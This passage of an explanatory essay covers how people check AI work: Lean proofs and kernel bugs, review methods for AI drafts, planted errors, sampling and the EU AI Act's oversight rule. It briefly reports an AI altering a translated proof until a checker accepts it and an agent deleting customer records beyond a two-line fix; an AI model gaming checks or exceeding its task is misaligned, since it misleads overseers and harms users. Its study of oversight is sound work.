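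In that case, someone would discover the mistake when they tried to prove the statement and couldn't. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it and give no sign of the error. For example, a statement that covered only whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1 would be trivially true, because there are none.

People can therefore skip the proof but have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the statement is two lines in Mathlib. Experts in number theory had vetted the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis well before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude did not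 choose what they had to prove.

Even two lines can take specialist knowledge to read. The statement excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there, and a reader has to know that it is only a convention.

Other statements are much longer. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult of these definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

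A checked proof may also cover less than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still contain a mistake. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written proof. Alpöge released no written proof that could differ from the code, but mathematicians still have to work out and explain the ideas in the code.

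### A false proof that passed two checkers

The kernel is a program and can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how this happened. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, and the false proof used an expression that got past both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of its design from the kernel. Similarly, the Bun port carried over an indexing mistake from the Zig code.

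Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) doubts the value of second checkers and reports no known case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, still thinks they help, because a false proof now has to exploit two separate bugs. The developers of Nanoda, a second checker, had also fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy should have caught the false proof.

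Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which has a mathematical proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision. A compiler fault could still make con-leche give a wrong result, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. The Riemann proof passed both versions, as well as the official kernel and several independent checkers, so it is very unlikely to be wrong in the way the Collatz proof was.

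### Where the specification runs out

Once people agree on the statement of a theorem, it completely specifies what a proof must establish, and no other requirement can emerge later. Programmers can sometimes work this way too. *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that proving software correct requires first describing in mathematical terms what it should do. This suits a proof checker like con-leche because its job, never accepting a false proof, is easy to state.

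Bun has no such description. Sumner could use the old program and its tests as a partial description, which most new software doesn't have. But the old program had bugs he wanted to remove, and the tests did not cover every situation. One regression involved text encoded in two-byte units. If a file ended with a stray single byte, the Zig version ignored it, but the Rust version crashed. No test covered this case, and Sumner's team restored the old behaviour after the problem appeared.

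Clinical work is even harder to specify. Order-entry software can check doses and allergies against fixed rules, but nobody can write a rule that identifies the right reply to every patient. The physician who asked a nauseous patient whether she could be pregnant raised a possibility her message didn't mention, so no program could have found that question by checking the draft against the message.

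## Designing a deliberate review

When an AI writes a reply to a patient, the hospital has to decide who will judge whether the reply is right and what that person will look at. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes the general point that oversight "does not arise incidentally". It also treats oversight as one layer of a larger safety system, because people cannot catch everything.

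### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Before opening an AI's draft, a doctor can read the patient's message and write down a likely diagnosis and the next step. One line is enough, such as "possible ketoacidosis, see the child today". If the draft is about a stomach virus, the doctor has a disagreement to resolve. This restores the judgement that came with writing the reply, without most of the typing.

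Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

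| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, holding back its suggestion more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did much better. Across all the questions, holding it back made no difference to the share of correct answers. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who had to answer first, wait or click before seeing its suggestion were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw it at once. Holding back the suggestion may therefore have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. The three ways of holding it back did not differ significantly, so answering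 first may work no better than a short delay.

Participants also rated these versions as more complex than the ones that showed the suggestion at once (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64). On average, they were about as willing to use either kind. But people who enjoy mental effort liked and trusted these versions less, even though they seemed to benefit more from them. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least, so a team that chooses a review tool by user satisfaction could end up with a poor one.

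Later tests with language models show both the value and the limits of recording an answer first. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 53 doctors diagnosed difficult kidney cases before seeing a suggestion from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. After seeing it, they had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for 44 doctors who worked without AI. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the doctors probably had fewer than 69 chances to be misled.

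The doctors were much worse at accepting good advice. GPT-5 had the right diagnosis for 178 of their wrong first answers, but they corrected only 85. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had written down. Their first answers were also right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew that help was coming, which would make answering first a weaker safeguard.

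Recording reviewers' first answers at least lets us count how often a wrong AI output leads them to abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes this as a measure of automation bias.

The kidney trial can't show whether the order mattered, because no group saw the suggestion first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 70 physicians and a diagnostic tool based on GPT-4. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they recorded their own answer first, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better. The AI scored about as well on its own as the physicians did with its help, so seeing its answer early probably helped them more often than it misled them.

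Physicians in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. Although the tool was instructed to analyse the case independently, its output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the physician had not yet answered. A system that asks for the reviewer's answer first should therefore keep that answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

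Answering first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. With only 10 minutes, people who could use a language model throughout scored 3.49, while those who had to work alone until the last third of the time scored 1.86. With 30 minutes, people with the model throughout scored 4.71 and those who started alone scored 5.77, although that difference was not significant by itself. This suggests that answering first can backfire when reviewers are in a hurry, although the experiment measured the quality of the essays, not how well people caught the model's errors.

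There is only weak evidence that asking reviewers questions about the AI's work helps, though it might seem quicker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who first answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions. Neither group did significantly better than people who answered no questions, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with lower accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three ways of making people stop and think did not reduce AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

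Answering before seeing the AI's answer is practical when the answer is short. A programmer would save no work by writing a 495-line change before reviewing the AI's version, but could first list the cases the change must handle. Students in one of Kazemitabaar's groups did something similar when they had to choose the next step before seeing the code for it. For the gym's billing program, a list that included refunds would have led the reviewer to the defect.

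### A second person

Another option is to have two people check the same work. If each catches 60% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 40% do when they always miss the same ones.

Hospitals have long used a *double check* for high-risk drugs, in which two nurses verify the patient and the medication before giving it. The second check prevents fewer errors than simple arithmetic suggests. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. That is a 29% reduction, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 extra checks. If each extra check took a minute (an invented figure), preventing one error would take about 19 hours of a nurse's time. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether the reduction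 mattered clinically, although it could be worth the time for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

Other comparisons have been too small or too vague to settle the matter. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, one hospital recorded four errors in seven months of single checking and five in the same months of the previous year, when two nurses checked. Those are far too few errors to reveal a difference. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

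In practice, double checks may often fall short of independent verification. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes routine checks that range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation. If a nurse holds out a syringe and says "five millilitres, right?", the colleague who nods has confirmed an answer without working one out. A pilot's read-back has the same weakness when it only repeats the controller's words. The review also found that nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a free colleague. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

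Two reviewers can also each assume that the other will find the problem. A team that adds a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's verdict and give the second the original material, such as the patient's message, as well as the AI's draft. A second AI could do the second review more cheaply, but it may miss the same problems as the first AI.

### Planting errors to see who finds them

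A team can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by putting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. A record of completed checks doesn't show this.

Airports do this with X-ray screening. Real weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so an officer can miss one without anyone finding out. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of some ordinary bags. The airport records every false image, so it can calculate what share each officer catches. Many countries require the practice, which is meant to make officers better at detecting threats and to identify those who miss too many.

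A team that reviews AI artefacts could measure how many errors it catches by planting some, such as a changed dose in a draft order or a condition removed from a piece of code. Anthropic similarly replaced harmless commands with dangerous ones in its test of permission prompts. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 20 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin would be about 21 points.

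The catch rate also makes it possible to estimate how many real errors got through. If the same reviewers found 30 real errors in a month, and that was 60% of the total, there were about 50 and the reviewers missed about 20. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

That condition is hard to meet. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some false threat images look unrealistic, because they have visual flaws or show an implausible scene, and that this could make the method less effective. Reviewers of AI work could likewise learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. People can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch an unfamiliar silent defect.

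Planted errors can reveal weaknesses that an average score hides. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards, but only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy to the drug. A hospital with that result could have its software check drugs against allergies and leave people to check for other hazards.

Planting errors may also improve reviewing. People in the experiment *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after they learned which ones they had missed, and Manzey's students accepted fewer wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail once. Planted errors could give reviewers similar experience before a real failure occurs. However, reviewers would spend time on them, and a planted error could take effect. An airport's false gun exists only on a screen, but a wrong dose planted in a real order could reach a patient, so the software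 must block every planted item until someone has restored the original.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a clinic sends out 10,000 AI-written appointment letters a month and has no time to read them all. Staff can still pick some at random and read those carefully. If a share *q* of the letters is wrong, the chance that any one of them is right is 1 − q, and the chance that *n* random letters are all right is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that number must be no higher than 0.05. The clinic therefore has to read

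n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

letters, rounded up.

| Share of letters that are wrong (q) | Letters to read (n) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by *q* gives nearly the same answer. The formula also works in reverse, so a clinic that reads 299 letters and finds no errors can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% are wrong. But this assumes that the readers notice every error. If they catch only half, the clinic needs to read 598 letters to have the same chance of finding an error when 1% are wrong. The clinic can estimate what share the readers catch by planting errors in some of the letters.

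Sampling estimates the quality of the letters, but it doesn't protect each patient. If 1% of the 10,000 letters are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of the 100 bad letters, and the other 97 will go out. Beyond those three, sampling helps only later patients, and only if the clinic responds to errors by correcting the AI or reading every letter for a while. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare but disastrous errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 letters, the clinic would have to read about 30,000.

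*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which a reviewer agreed with the AI, to find out whether the reviewer was just approving everything. It also suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason when they agree, not only when they disagree. That takes longer, and a reviewer in a hurry could paste in the same reason every time.

### Full review for what nobody can undo

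Sampling makes sense when a single error does little harm or someone can correct it later. But some errors do serious harm that nobody can undo, such as injecting a patient with the wrong drug or sending confidential records to a stranger. Before any step that could do such harm, a person should review the whole artefact, however accurate the AI usually is.

For reversible steps, limiting the damage can be safer than trying to find every error in advance. In a *staged release*, a team gives a change to a small group of users, watches for problems and then extends it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the team undoes the change. This restores some of the feedback people got when they did the work themselves, though it can also miss silent defects.

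Teams can also make more steps reversible. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. These measures take little effort and give people a chance to correct mistakes they notice late. But reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. For example, restoring yesterday's price list won't cancel the orders that customers placed at the wrong price.

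Sorting work by risk can go wrong if a busy team labels too much of it low-risk, or if an agent does more than the task seemed to require. The agent that deleted the gym's customer records was supposed to make a two-line fix. Sorting by what an agent can change is therefore safer than sorting by its description of the job.

Another approach is to sort cases by the AI's confidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar to have AI read the scans it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. This could save a lot of time, and in his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance brought no average improvement in accuracy anyway. However, no clinician would see the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong, which is also the weakness of asking people to review only the changes that an agent flags.

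### A team with 1,000 changes a week

To see how these methods fit together, consider a software team that receives 1,000 AI-made changes a week. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- 2% of the changes are wrong, which makes 20 errors a week.
- 100 of the changes are irreversible and contain two of the errors. The other 900 are reversible and contain 18.
- A quick approval takes 2 minutes and catches 10% of errors.
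- A full review takes 12 minutes and catches 60%.
- Two independent full reviews together catch 80%, slightly less than the 84% they would catch if their misses were unrelated.
- Staged release takes 8 hours of monitoring a week and reveals half of the errors that reach it.

The team could approve everything quickly, give everything a full review, or sort the changes by whether they can be reversed. If it sorts them, two people independently review each irreversible change, which takes 40 hours. The team also plants 10 errors a week among those changes, which takes 4 hours. It puts all the reversible changes through staged release and reads a random 60 of them, which takes 12 hours.

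| Plan | Reviewer hours a week | Irreversible errors that escape | Reversible errors that reach all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval of everything | 33 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| Full review of everything | 200 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Sorting by reversibility | 64 | 0.4 | 8.6 |

Sorting takes about a third the time of a full review and halves the number of irreversible errors that escape. Slightly more reversible errors reach all users. Another 8.6 affect a small group before the team undoes them, so they count as escaped errors too, although they do less harm. The table leaves out the time needed to repair them.

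The result depends heavily on what share of errors staged release reveals. If it revealed only 20%, about 13.8 reversible errors a week would reach everyone, and the full review would look much better. The team could also do a full review of everything and then a staged release, which would cut the 7.2 errors to 3.6 but take 208 hours.

The weekly sample checks the assumed error rate. It catches fewer than one error, so it barely changes the number that escape. After five weeks the team has read 300 changes. If about 1.7% of changes are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the team has a 95% chance of having found at least one. The planted errors test the other main assumption. After ten weeks there have been 100 of them, enough to measure the two reviewers' combined catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. A combined rate of 65% would mean that the second reviewer was mostly missing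 the same errors as the first.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It does not cover every AI that drafts an email or edits code. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule, which requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

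- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The second point is about automation bias, which the article names. The measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which is consistent with sorting work by its stakes. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Separate verification matters because nurses' double checks may often amount to one nurse agreeing with another.

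Most of these duties fall on the system's *provider*, usually the company that developed it. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, another article requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. Systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must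 comply by 2 August 2030.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Lyell's medical students knew that the prescribing alerts could be wrong, but they still followed most of the false ones. Rewards may not be enough either. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants submitted AI answers that lacked important details even though the researchers offered a bonus for the best response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A provider could therefore improve oversight more by making corrections as easy as approvals than by adding another warning about automation bias.

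*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual but cannot control whether a hospital gives each reviewer 30 seconds or ten minutes.

### When oversight becomes a formality

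Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that they assume, without establishing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. As a result, the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm they cause. For example, an agency could have an official approve hundreds of decisions a day and blame that official when one is wrong. The article proposes shifting the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions.

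Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a rule that only required their approval would have provided little protection.

One reply is that Article 14 requires more than a human presence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that a person must be able to override the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that oversight must be effective, and that the overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision. It contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to require a person in each decision. Someone who monitors a system well and can intervene may provide better protection than someone who approves every output without reading it.

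This answers the objection only if someone can tell whether oversight is effective, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges that a threshold is hard to set. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes checking how often and why reviewers reject or correct the AI's output, how long they spend, and whether they have the authority to refuse. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Reviewers might be fixing trivial wording, or the AI might be very poor. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because an accurate AI gives reviewers little to correct. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the team already knows which items are wrong.

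Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require organisations to measure catch rates. The amended Act calls for the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the article, and these could specify what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027, if anything determines whether human review is a real safeguard, it will be contracts. For instance, a hospital buying software that drafts drug orders could require that the software can safely insert deliberate errors and report how many the hospital's clinicians catch.
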